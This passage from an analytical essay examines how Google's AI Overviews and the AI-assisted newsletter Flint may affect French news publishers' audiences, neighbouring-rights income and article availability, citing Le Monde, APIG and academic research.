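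AI Overviews reached France only on 22 July 2026. *Le Monde* has had no sudden fall in audience since then, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, points to traffic from its app. The publishers' alliance APIG, which filed a complaint in August, also reports no massive effect yet. APIG has an incentive to report any losses it finds, so this is fairly good evidence about the first months. It doesn't show what will happen once more readers get used to the summaries, or how smaller sites without a popular app will do.

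Payments from technology companies might replace some of the lost income. French publishers have "neighbouring rights", which entitle them to money when platforms reuse their articles. But sylvaindeaure points out in *Le jour d'après* that these payments depend partly on a publisher's audience, so a publisher that loses visits to AI summaries may also be paid less. Direct licensing favours large titles. Papaevangelou, Rebillard and Smyrnaios found in *De l’internet à l’IA, bis repetita entre médias et géants du numérique ?* that media differ greatly in their strategic value to technology companies. At the time, Google's parent company Alphabet and Meta had not taken up French publishers' requests for deals covering AI. Google has since entered negotiations, but it launched AI Overviews in France before reaching an agreement.

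Flint could both help and hurt publishers. A newsletter that links to articles sends readers to publishers' sites, which is better for publishers than a summary that keeps readers on Google. But if Flint GPT's texts tell subscribers all they want to know, subscribers could stop visiting those sites, even if the texts link to the sources. A company that pays Flint €125 a month is paying for the selection of articles, and Flint's sales page doesn't mention giving publishers a share.

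Flint depends on those publishers surviving and keeping their articles open. The legal librarian commented below the Outils Froids review that paid legal publishers didn't offer RSS feeds, which let software detect new articles automatically. If general newspapers respond to falling search traffic by putting more articles behind a paywall, Flint's robots will have fewer to choose from, and subscribers will more often click on a recommended article they can't read.
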